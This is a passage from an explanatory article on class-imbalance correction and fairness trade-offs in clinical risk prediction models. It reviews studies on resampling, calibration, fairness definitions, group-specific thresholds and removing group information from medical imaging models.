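| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 84% |
| 10% | 35% | 92% |
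| 30% | 68% | 98% |

A doctor who didn't know about the balancing could make bad decisions with these risks. Suppose she operates when the risk is 10% or more, because she accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In the running example, a balanced model gives a risk of 10% to patients whose true risk is 2.2%, so she would be accepting up to 44 unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

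Balancing also explains why a 50% threshold seems to work better afterwards. In balanced data, a patient reaches 50% when the true odds multiplied by *k* equal 1, meaning that the true risk equals the original prevalence. Balancing the labels and keeping the 50% threshold is therefore the same as leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to the original prevalence of 17%. This sets the threshold by prevalence instead of by medical arguments. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, it would mean accepting up to 99 false alarms per case found.

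In theory, the AUROC doesn't improve, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the order of the patients unchanged. Balancing all four cells, however, multiplies the odds by 4 in group A and by 19 in group B. A patient with a true risk of 10% would get a predicted risk of 31% in group A and 68% in group B. The balancing removes the physiological difference from the model, so a test score of 2 would give a predicted risk of 88% in both groups, when the true risks are 65% in group A and 28% in group B.

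### Undoing the shift

The developer knows *k*, so they can correct the predicted risk by dividing its odds by *k*. A risk of 35% has odds of 0.54, and dividing by 4.9 gives 0.11, or a risk of 10% again. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction for models trained on balanced data. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

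A developer who doesn't know *k* can estimate the shift from patients with the original mix. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* (2026), which studied stroke patients who reach hospital late, did this at a second hospital. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A logistic regression scored 0.180 with SMOTE, 0.123 after this recalibration, and 0.122 when trained without SMOTE. Recalibration removed nearly all the error that SMOTE had added, but the resulting model was no better than one trained without rebalancing.

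The simple correction works only under certain conditions. The ill people in the balanced data must have the same mix of measurements as those in the original data. Random copying preserves this mix on average, but SMOTE, which creates artificial patients, does not. The model must also be flexible enough to fit the data, because otherwise rebalancing can change more than the average risk it predicts. The correction also cannot restore the information lost when undersampling discards patients.

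If the developer balances all four cells, each group needs its own correction, which is possible only if the model uses group membership. In the earlier example of the rash and the swelling, a model without group information correctly gives people with the swelling a risk of 44%. After balancing all four cells, it gives them 96%, and dividing the odds by 4.9 lowers this only to 84%. A single correction can't fix the error because balancing made the swelling, which is typical of group B, look far more common among ill people than it is.

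### The case for leaving the data alone

The statistician Thomas Lumley asked in the title of a 2023 blog post, *Class imbalance*, whether imbalance is a bug or a feature. Doctors are taught to expect horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, because common diseases are common. A model that rarely predicts a rare disease is consistent with that advice. In *Horses or Zebras?* (2025), Lumley gives two good reasons for wanting a model to predict a rare disease more often. One is that the disease is more common where doctors will use the model than in the training data. The other is that missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm.

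Neither reason applies merely because a label is rare. If prevalence will differ, the developer can adjust the odds using Bayes' rule. If missed cases are worse than false alarms, the developer can give them more weight in the loss or lower the threshold. Lumley shows that, for a logistic regression of the right form, oversampling, adjusting for prevalence and adjusting the penalties all amount to changing the model's intercept, a constant that raises or lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Moving the threshold has the same effect on classifications without changing the predicted risks.

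Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty either, as Drummond and Holte argued in *Severe Class Imbalance* (2005). As imbalance grows, even the best possible classifier makes almost as many errors as one that always predicts the common label. In group A of the running example, calling everyone healthy misclassifies 20% of people, while the best rule misclassifies 11%. In group B, the figures are 5% and 4%.

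#### Ovarian tumours

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) tested the argument on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. They trained logistic regressions on four fifths of the women, using the original data and versions rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The models predicted malignancy from age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths on its inner wall. They tested every model on the remaining women, without rebalancing that data.

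The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. With the original data and a threshold of 50%, sensitivity was about 30% and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly called negative) was 96%. Balancing raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to around 75%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data, had a similar effect without balancing.

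The balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of malignancy. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so by the formula, balancing should multiply the odds by 4.2. The measured shifts correspond to factors of 3.7 to 4.5. By the study's measure of benefit, using the balanced models to decide whom to treat, with a risk threshold of 30% or more, would have been worse than treating nobody.

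Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 situations, 2,000 times each, in which 1%, 10% or 30% of patients had the disease. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when the disease was rare. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, undersampling left about 25 ill and 25 healthy people to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed.

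#### Machine-learning models

More flexible methods than logistic regression might still benefit from rebalancing. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) combined six methods with four kinds of rebalancing and with none, and compared the resulting 30 models in 18 simulated situations with prevalences of 50%, 20% or 2%.

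On average, no method was better calibrated after balancing than on the original data, and balancing usually made the predicted risks too high. Its effect on how well models ranked patients by risk depended on the method. At a prevalence of 2%, balancing improved the AUROC of random forests and of support vector machines, which look for a boundary between ill and healthy patients. It worsened the AUROC of XGBoost, which uses decision trees, as random forests do. In theory, balancing would not change a perfect model's ranking, but the procedure used to fit a real model may work badly when one label is scarce.

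There was also one exception for calibration, as random forests trained on copied patients stayed well calibrated in the simulations with a prevalence of 20%. But when Carriero and colleagues used real data from 34,098 intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days, every kind of balancing led to overestimated risks. Balancing improved the ranking of patients only for support vector machines, and only slightly.

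Recalibration removed the average error but often left some miscalibration. Some models still gave risks that were too extreme or too moderate. Carriero and colleagues used a correction that only added a constant to the log-odds, so it could not have fixed that kind of error. A more flexible correction might have done better.

#### Ten real prediction tasks

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test on real data in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained models for ten clinical tasks, covering 605,842 patients and prevalences from 2% to 35%, and changed only the balance of labels in the training data. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the balancing method.

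One task was to predict obstructed coronary arteries in 4,407 Danish patients with new chest pain, 11% of whom had them:

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.089 |
| Oversampled | 0.76 | 0.201 |
| Undersampled | 0.75 | 0.212 |
| SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.198 |

Predicting an 11% risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.099. The balanced models had worse Brier scores than that, although they ranked patients about as well as the original model.

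Balancing clearly improved the AUROC in one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but also made the Brier score seven times as large. Andersen and colleagues tested only balancing to equal numbers of the two labels and note that a milder ratio, such as one ill patient to four healthy ones, might distort the risks less. They recommend training on the original data where possible and adjusting the threshold. Some developers already train on the original data. *IHIT-BED* (2025), which describes a model that detects bacteria in the blood, leaves a prevalence of 7% uncorrected because balancing is reported to harm calibration.

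#### A study that found large gains

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, reached a more favourable result. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days; 10% did. The AUROC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and 0.96 with ADASYN. Sensitivity also rose, though the predicted risks became too high.

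The gain probably comes from how they tested the models. They scored each version of the data by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of it and testing on the rest. If the rebalancing came first, the test patients included artificial ones that lay between real patients in the training data, and such patients are easy to recognise. The results fit this explanation. Undersampling, which creates no artificial patients, raised the random forest's AUROC only to 0.83. It also raised the positive predictive value of logistic regression from 53% to 70%, as one would expect if half of the test patients had returned to hospital instead of a tenth.

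### The case for correcting

None of these studies reports results separately for patient groups. A model with good overall calibration can still miss most of the ill people in a small group, which is the problem advocates of rebalancing want to solve.

#### Copying the deaths in one group

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, add copies to only one of the four cells. To improve predictions for Black patients, for example, they copy only the records of Black patients who died. They train 20 neural networks, using from 0 to 19 extra copies of each of these records, and choose one network by its performance on separate patients. Doctors would use the chosen model only for Black patients and other models for other groups.

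One task was to predict deaths in hospital from 14,681 intensive care records, in which 13.5% of the patients died and 9.6% were Black. The ordinary model correctly predicted 61% of all deaths but 50% of those among Black patients. In the four groups with the weakest results, copying raised sensitivity by 6% to 38% of its original value. For patients aged 90 or over, it rose from 51% to 66%. A second task was to predict which breast cancer patients would die within five years, using 199,000 records. Copying raised sensitivity from 62% to 78% for Asian patients and from 58% to 75% for patients in their forties. Afrose and colleagues left the test data in their natural mix, so these gains don't come from artificial test patients.

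But lowering the threshold for one group could also explain these results. If a model can recognise group B, adding copies of the group's ill people until there are 475 multiplies its odds of illness by 4.75. In the running example, this would raise sensitivity in group B from 32% to 62%, as would lowering the group's threshold from 50% to 17%. Some results suggest that the networks had learned to predict higher risks rather than what is distinctive about a group. For hospital deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients, the model trained with extra copies of Black patients' deaths had higher sensitivity than the models trained with extra copies from the patients' own groups.

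Afrose and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each group, without copying, and judged them insufficient. They found that thresholds chosen on a small group's few validation patients worked poorly on new ones. This is a real difficulty, but their comparison doesn't settle which method is better. They chose the thresholds to optimise two summary measures, not to match the sensitivity that copying achieved, and any model can reach a given sensitivity if the threshold is low enough. The methods should be compared by how many false alarms they produce at the same sensitivity. For patients under 30, copying produced enough false alarms that the average of sensitivity and specificity fell.

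Two of their other results are useful whichever explanation is right. Giving a group's deaths more weight worked about as well as copying them, as expected from Lumley's argument. A model trained only on a group's own patients did worse than the ordinary model on almost every measure because the group had too few patients, as in Chen and colleagues' work on intensive care patients.

#### Generated images

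Ktena and colleagues generated equal numbers of images for each group but kept each diagnosis as common as in the original data, so their method avoids much of the shift that statisticians warn about.

They tested it on three kinds of image:

- **Tissue samples.** The task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, and the groups were hospitals. Generated images, combined with random changes of colour, raised accuracy at a new hospital by 7.7 percentage points. Within the training hospitals, generated images helped most when two of them had supplied only 100 labelled images.
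- **Chest X-rays.** They trained on 201,055 images from CheXpert and tested on 17,723 from the NIH collection. The AUROC improved by 5.2%, and the gap between groups shrank by 44.6%.
- **Skin images.** Sensitivity for high-risk conditions improved by 63.5% on images unlike the training data, and the gap between groups became 7.5 times smaller.

These headline figures all measure how well a model performs in a new setting. They don't show how much a clinic would gain if its patients resembled those in the training data, and none of them measures calibration. Part of the benefit may come from extra real data. For the tissue samples, the generator learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images as well as 455,954 labelled with a diagnosis. The unlabelled images gave it information about how tissue looks at different hospitals, which copying the labelled images could not supply.

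#### Filling all four cells

Ma and colleagues, whose theorems link imbalance to gaps in sensitivity, also prove conditions under which filling all four cells narrows such a gap. They compare several ways of filling the cells in their simulation with 5,000 people in group A and 4,000 in group B, where the gap was 28 points. "Adaptive" is their own method for choosing how many patients to add to each cell.

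| | Gap in sensitivity | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28 points | 62% | 0.77 |
| Four cells balanced by reweighting | 24 points | 73% | 0.79 |
| Four cells balanced by SMOTE | 21 points | 76% | 0.81 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 17 points | 73% | 0.81 |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 14 points | 75% | 0.82 |

The adaptive method starts from the original data and tries changing the number of added patients in one cell at a time. It keeps the change that narrows the gap most, as long as accuracy on real patients in their natural mix stays within one percentage point of the original. It stops when no further change helps enough. Half of the gap still remained, because equal numbers don't make the disease look the same in both groups.

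The AUROC improved here, unlike in most studies of label balancing. The models had no group information, so changing the mix of groups among the ill people could change how a model ranked patients. SMOTE also did better than reweighting, perhaps because its artificial patients filled gaps between the real ones. However, Ma and colleagues have no medical data. Their real example is about reoffending by men and women, where the adaptive method again narrowed the gap more than full balancing did. When they also adjusted the thresholds, full balancing was sometimes less accurate than leaving the data alone.

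### A test population that favours one side

The rise in accuracy from 62% to 76% depends on whom Ma and colleagues tested. One third of their training data came from ill people, but they tested every model on 5,000 people from each cell, so half of the test population was ill. That mix favours models trained on balanced data. They acknowledge that the original model may be more accurate on the true mix of ill and healthy people.

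The running example shows how much this choice can matter. The table compares the best model for the original data with the best model for four equal cells, both at a threshold of 50%:

| | Accuracy on the true population | Accuracy on four equal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90% | 72% |
| All four cells balanced | 84% | 84% |

Each model is more accurate than the other on the population that resembles its own training data. The gap in sensitivity doesn't depend on which population the models are tested on, so Ma and colleagues' finding that balancing narrows the gap still holds. But their accuracy figures don't show that a clinic would make fewer mistakes with the balanced model.

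### What the two sides dispute

The studies differ in what they balance and where they test it:

| | What they balanced | Main measures | Test population |
|---|---|---|---|
| van den Goorbergh and colleagues | Labels | Calibration, AUROC | Natural mix |
| Carriero and colleagues | Labels | Calibration, AUROC | Natural mix |
| Andersen and colleagues | Labels | Calibration, AUROC | Natural mix |
| Afrose and colleagues | The rare label in one group | Sensitivity by group | Natural mix |
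| Ktena and colleagues | Groups | Accuracy, AUROC or sensitivity, and gaps between groups | Familiar and new settings |
| Ma and colleagues | All four cells | Gap in sensitivity, accuracy | Four equal cells |

The critics have a strong case against balancing labels when the goal is to predict risk, because balancing distorts the predicted risks, rarely improves how patients are ranked, and has no benefit that a lower threshold wouldn't also give. But they didn't test giving extra weight to a small patient group, so their experiments don't show that doing so is useless. To answer the critics, a study that finds higher sensitivity in one group also needs to report false alarms and calibration for that group.

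There is disagreement about whether a developer should change the data or the threshold when a model finds too few ill people in one group. If the model uses group membership and fits both groups well, changing the threshold is simpler and keeps the predicted risks accurate. If the model can't fit both groups at once, giving the small group extra weight in training can do more than a threshold change, because it shifts the model towards the signs that matter in that group. Any gain for the small group may make the model less accurate for the large one. A developer can check for a real improvement by comparing the AUROC within the small group before and after reweighting, on real patients the model hasn't seen.

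### Copies and new patients

Many people who call for more balanced data want hospitals to recruit more patients from small groups. The evidence against copying records has little bearing on that, because copying adds no new people. Lumley describes a heavily weighted case as "one unusually-valuable zebra, not a small herd of zebra clones". Using each of group B's 100 ill people 64 times fills 6,400 rows with the same 100 people.

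Software that treats the rows as separate people will also underestimate the uncertainty. It would calculate a standard error of 0.018 for the log-odds of illness in group B, when the true figure is still 0.10. Recruiting another 8,000 people from group B at random would add about 400 ill people and reduce the true standard error to 0.046.

Copying images also can't add a form of the disease that is missing from the data. In the earlier example, only five of the 1,000 melanomas were on dark skin. If between 18% and 46% of melanomas in Black patients are acral, there is a 5% to 37% chance that none of the five is. In that case, copying or blending the five images would not teach a model what a melanoma under a nail looks like. A generator could help only if it had learned this from other images, which is why Ktena and colleagues' unlabelled images matter.

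Recruiting new patients can shift the risks too, if most of them are ill. Suppose hospitals supply 400 more ill people from group B and no healthy ones. The group's odds of illness in the data become five times too high, so the developer has to divide the model's predicted odds by five after training. The corrected model still has the benefit of learning from 500 ill people instead of 100. If the developer sets the same number aside for testing, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 60% falls from 10 percentage points to about 4, without the expense of recruiting 8,000 people at random. The approach works only if the hospital patients are typical of ill people in group B. If doctors tend to diagnose the group late, the new cases will mostly be advanced, and a model trained on them may still miss early disease.

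## Which quantity to equalise when prevalence differs

A developer who rebalances data or moves a threshold to make a model fairer has to decide what should be equal between the groups. It could be the share of patients the model classifies as positive, its error rates, or how often patients with the same predicted risk have the condition. When prevalence differs, an imperfect model usually can't equalise all three, so critics can almost always find a measure by which it is biased.

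### Three kinds of equality

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means the model classifies the same share of each group as positive. Equalised odds means the model has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the same sensitivity. Calibration by group means predicted risks match observed frequencies within each group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration by group doesn't depend on any later decision. One can therefore check it before choosing a threshold.

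The table applies these definitions to the running example. The first two models are the ones from earlier, with a threshold of 50%. The third classifies the same share of each group as positive, and its total number of positives equals that of the model that uses group membership.

| | Called positive | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the group: A | 16% | 62% | 4.5% | 77% |
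| Model that knows the group: B | 2% | 32% | 0.7% | 71% |
| Score-only model: A | 15% | 58% | 3.7% | 80% |
| Score-only model: B | 6% | 58% | 3.7% | 46% |
| Equal shares: A | 13% | 54% | 3.0% | 82% |
| Equal shares: B | 13% | 76% | 10% | 29% |

The score-only model satisfies equalised odds, but a positive result is right four times out of five in group A and less than half the time in group B. The model that also uses group membership is calibrated in both groups, but it detects a much smaller share of ill people in group B than in group A. Someone who compares sensitivities will call this model biased, and someone who compares positive predictive values will call the score-only model biased.

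The third model satisfies demographic parity, but only by using group membership. A positive result requires a test score of at least 1.89 in group A and 1.28 in group B. A score of 1.5 is therefore negative in group A, where the risk at that score is 40%, and positive in group B, where it is 13%.

### Why the measures conflict

A short calculation shows why error rates and positive predictive values can't both be equal. In a group of *n* people with prevalence *p*, a model finds sensitivity × *p* × *n* ill people and raises false positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *n* false alarms. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the number of false alarms per ill person found is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

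false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or detects no ill patients. Conversely, if the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate is the same in both groups, their PPVs will differ. The score-only model is about 16 times as likely to call an ill person positive as a healthy person in both groups. The odds of illness are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 19 in group B. After a positive result, they rise to about 16 to 4 in group A, a PPV of 80%, and 16 to 19 in group B, a PPV of 46%.

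Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, a high-risk rating could not be equally reliable for both groups without some inequality of the kind ProPublica criticised.

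Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar conflict for predicted risks, without any threshold. They ask for calibration in each group, the same average risk for ill people in both groups, and the same average risk for healthy people in both. Calibration makes the average risk in a group equal to its prevalence. If *y* is the average risk given to the ill and *x* the average given to the healthy, then *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to

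*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so is the left side, and the groups must have the same odds of illness. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0, *y* is 1 and the left side is undefined. In the running example, the model that uses group membership gives ill people an average risk of 59% in group A and 36% in group B, and healthy people 10% and 3%. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

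Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that more women than men carry. An imperfect test will give risk estimates that are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or assign a higher average risk to carriers of one sex than the other, or assign a higher average risk to non-carriers of one sex than the other. This follows from arithmetic, so better medical knowledge would help only by making the test close to perfect.

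#### What the theorems allow

A developer can still combine calibrated risks with equal error rates by using a different threshold for each group. If the model that knows the group used thresholds of 55% in group A and 20% in group B, it would make the same decisions as the score-only model, with a sensitivity of 58% in both groups. The doctor would also see an accurate risk for each patient. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes equal error rates, which may be a desirable aim, from the much stricter demand that ill people in both groups get the same distribution of risks.

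*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where prevalence is about 50% in one group and 30% in the other. With a shared threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is 27% in the first group and 9% in the second, and the model misses 28% and 53% of positive cases, respectively. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% brings both of its error rates to about 27%. Chouldechova's identity then gives a positive predictive value of about 54% for the second group, down from 69%, while the first group's stays at 73%.

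The choice of measure depends partly on how doctors will use the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal shares of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads and compares with a threshold. That is sensible, but calibration alone isn't enough. If 5% of group B is ill, a model that gave everyone in the group a risk of 5% would be calibrated for that group but wouldn't help find its ill members. A developer should also check that the model ranks patients well within each group.

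### The cost of demographic parity

Demographic parity has a cost that no improvement in the test can remove. In any group, the number of people called positive minus the number who are ill equals the false alarms minus the missed cases. The share called positive therefore can't differ from the prevalence by more than the error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake. If a model calls the same share *q* of both groups positive, then

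error rate in A ≥ |prevalence in A − *q*|

error rate in B ≥ |*q* − prevalence in B|

The sum of the two right-hand sides is at least the distance between the prevalences, so

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |prevalence in A − prevalence in B|

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound, which implies that at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. In the running example, the two error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points. Suppose the test were perfect and the developer still insisted on equal shares:

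| Share called positive in both groups | Ill people missed in A | False alarms in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,200 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 600 | 150 |
| 20% | 0 | 300 |

In the last row, only 3% of the 10,000 people get a wrong result, but all of those errors are in group B. The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, and Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error rate can hide a large one in a small group. With the actual test, demographic parity raises the sum of the two error rates from 15 to 22 percentage points.

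Demographic parity makes more sense for distributing resources or opportunities than for diagnosis. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may require it, and Petersen and colleagues think it may suit the distribution of scarce resources. Their diagnostic example is a model that diagnoses breast cancer at the same rate in men and women. Because the disease is far rarer in men, such a model would have to overdiagnose men, miss many women, or both.

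### Removing group information from a model

Medical images reveal patients' sex, age and race, so some developers try to remove this information from their models. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then uses it to calculate a risk. One way to remove group information is to train a second network to predict the patient's group from the representation, and to penalise the first network whenever the prediction is correct.

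If this works completely, the representations, and therefore the predictions, have the same distribution in both groups. This is demographic parity, so the bound applies. A developer can instead remove the group differences separately among ill people and among healthy people, which leads to equalised odds. The representation may then still contain information about the group, because it contains information about who is likely to be ill, and prevalence differs between the groups.

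Even that version can hide real differences. Petersen and colleagues describe a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. The model would have to treat a milder case in one group like a more severe case in the other to make ill people's representations look alike across groups. Tissue may also obscure a disease more in one group, and the model should then be less confident about those patients.

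#### Five tabular and two X-ray tasks

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on five tabular data sets from outside medicine and on two diseases in CheXpert. To enlarge the differences in prevalence, they removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In CheXpert, they removed half of the ill women. The table compares standard training with the strongest removal of group information. The gaps are differences between groups, in percentage points.

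| | AUROC | Gap in share called positive | Gap in error rates | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 → 0.79 | 40 → 4 | 28 → 40 | 18 → 49 |
| Dutch (census) | 0.90 → 0.71 | 30 → 1 | 5 → 31 | 27 → 63 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 → 0.67 | 43 → 5 | 20 → 28 | 50 → 71 |
| Taiwan (credit) | 0.75 → 0.68 | 7 → 1 | 8 → 14 | 19 → 28 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 → 0.64 | 21 → 2 | 15 → 11 | 23 → 33 |
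| Fluid in the lungs | 0.84 → 0.83 | 15 → 1 | 10 → 5 | 8 → 16 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85 → 0.84 | 13 → 1 | 9 → 5 | 9 → 17 |

In every task, removing group information brought the shares close to equality but widened the gap in positive predictive value. The gap in error rates grew in four tasks but shrank in COMPAS and in both medical tasks, where the AUROC also barely fell. The paper concludes that this kind of removal is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. Its X-ray results support that conclusion for calibration and positive predictive value, but not for error rates.

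In the running example, the model that knows the group has a sensitivity 30 points higher in group A. The score-only model has no gap, and under demographic parity the gap is 22 points in favour of group B. Removing some group information can therefore undo the effect of unequal prevalence on sensitivity, and removing more can reverse it. Removal was also incomplete in the X-ray tasks, where a separate program could still guess patients' sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that benefits in earlier studies came from such incomplete removal.

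Removing group information separately among positive and negative cases lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03. The gap in error rates shrank to between 1 and 8 points in six tasks but grew in Communities and Crime, where one cell had fewer than 80 records. The gap in positive predictive value, however, grew in six of the seven tasks, reaching 13 and 15 points in the X-ray tasks. Calibration also became less equal between men and women.

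This version has an advantage when prevalence changes, for example when doctors use the model at another hospital, because making ill people look alike across groups, and healthy people likewise, doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal prevalence, then tested them on tabular data from which they had removed three quarters of one group's positive cases. The gap in error rates stayed at 3 to 5 points with this version, while the gap in the share called positive rose from 2 to 19 points with the other version.

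#### The same hospital or another one

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing group information cannot improve a model's performance when test patients come from the same population as training patients. Removing it discards useful information if it helps to predict the disease, and makes no difference if it doesn't, because a well-trained model would have ignored it anyway. The proof assumes unlimited data, but their experiments on five medical image collections were consistent with it, as accuracy stayed about the same or fell in both groups.

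They then altered one group's training data and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped that group when they had corrupted its images and the model could easily recognise its members. It helped little when they had dropped patients to create a false difference in prevalence, or had changed labels.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found more evidence in favour of removing group information. Among the 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, those that encoded more about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps in underdiagnosis between groups. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that reweight groups or remove group information could close this gap with a similar AUROC. Among models predicting "no finding",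 however, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as the theorems imply.

The main benefit appeared at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient characteristic. Choosing the model that encoded the least group information led to smaller gaps in the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. This is compatible with the proof of futility, which covers only patients from the same population. What a model learns about age at one hospital may reflect who gets an X-ray there. They nonetheless advise against removing real causes, such as sex in breast cancer, and say that a model's reliance on them should match their true effect.

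#### Does debiasing erase real disease patterns?

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that writes chest X-ray reports so that it kept less information about patients' age, sex and race. They then compared how often each finding appeared in its reports and in radiologists' reports on the same patients. In the twelve combinations of group and finding that they list, the two shares differed by at most 8 percentage points. They conclude that the method largely preserves strong disease patterns.

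But similar levels don't guarantee that the model preserves differences between groups. In the radiologists' reports, 82% of women and 75% of men had fluid around the lungs, a gap of 8 points before rounding. In the model's reports, the figures were 84% and 80%, a gap of about 4 points. The model didn't narrow every gap, as the one between Black and white patients grew slightly, and the check doesn't include a model without debiasing for comparison. It also covers only findings present in at least 70% of a group, and a rare disease that mainly affects one group would be a harder test.

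### Giving the model the patient's group

The opposite approach is to give the model each patient's group, most simply as an added input. In the running example, this requires one more parameter, which lowers the log-odds of illness by 1.56 (standard error 0.11) for everyone in group B. The model can still use all patients' data to learn how test scores relate to disease.

Separate models for each group are more flexible but need more patients, which is why they did worse in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Afrose and colleagues. As a compromise, a developer could share most of the model across groups and let only some inputs have different weights in each group, such as the rash and the swelling in the example.

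Separate equations can work well when there is enough data. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, use different formulas for women and men to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. Their developers had records from more than three million adults. PREVENT leaves out race, which an earlier set of American equations included.

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, argue for using sex in models of liver disease. They rebuilt four kinds of model on records of 583 Indian patients, and all four missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men, by 3 to 24 percentage points. Relative to other measurements, two liver enzymes were more closely associated with disease in women than in men. Albumin, a blood protein, was more closely associated with disease in men. They suggest choosing a model's inputs separately for each sex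 and criticise using the same blood test cutoffs for men and women.

The data set contains only 142 women, 92 of them ill, so it can't show very precisely which inputs work best for women. Straw and Wu also tried balancing the sexes with synthetic patients, which left women worse off in three of the four models. In logistic regression, the gap in missed cases rose from 24 to 29 points. Judging by their counts, this may be because most of the synthetic women were healthy. The share of women with liver disease fell from 65% to 31%, while the share of men fell only from 73% to 54%. Balancing the numbers of men and women therefore increased the difference in prevalence, and the ratio of men's odds of illness to women's rose from 1.5 to 2.6.

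#### Thresholds by group

A developer can also keep one model and give each group its own threshold, as some hospitals do for troponin because the same level means different things in men and women. A calibrated risk of 20% already means the same thing in both groups, so different thresholds for calibrated risks need another justification.

In the running example, the thresholds that equalise sensitivity, 55% for group A and 20% for group B, imply different judgements about harm. At 55%, a doctor accepts up to 0.8 false alarms for each ill person found, and at 20% up to 4. Equalising sensitivity therefore means treating a missed case as almost five times as bad, relative to a false alarm, in group B as in group A. A difference in prevalence alone does not justify this, but there could be medical reasons for it. For example, if doctors usually diagnose a disease later in group B, as they do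 melanoma in Black patients, a positive result may bring those patients more benefit.

Small samples are a problem here too, because the developer has to choose group B's threshold using data from few ill people. The law may also restrict the use of group membership. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services requires healthcare providers who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that support decisions about patient care and use race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule doesn't ban such inputs, so a hospital can keep using one if it has a good medical reason.

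### Race and the kidney equations

The strongest objection to using group membership concerns race, which is a poor stand-in for biology. Equations for kidney function show what happens when doctors use race and when they stop.

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a muscle waste product, from the blood. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. In the studies behind a widely used equation from 2009, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The equation therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

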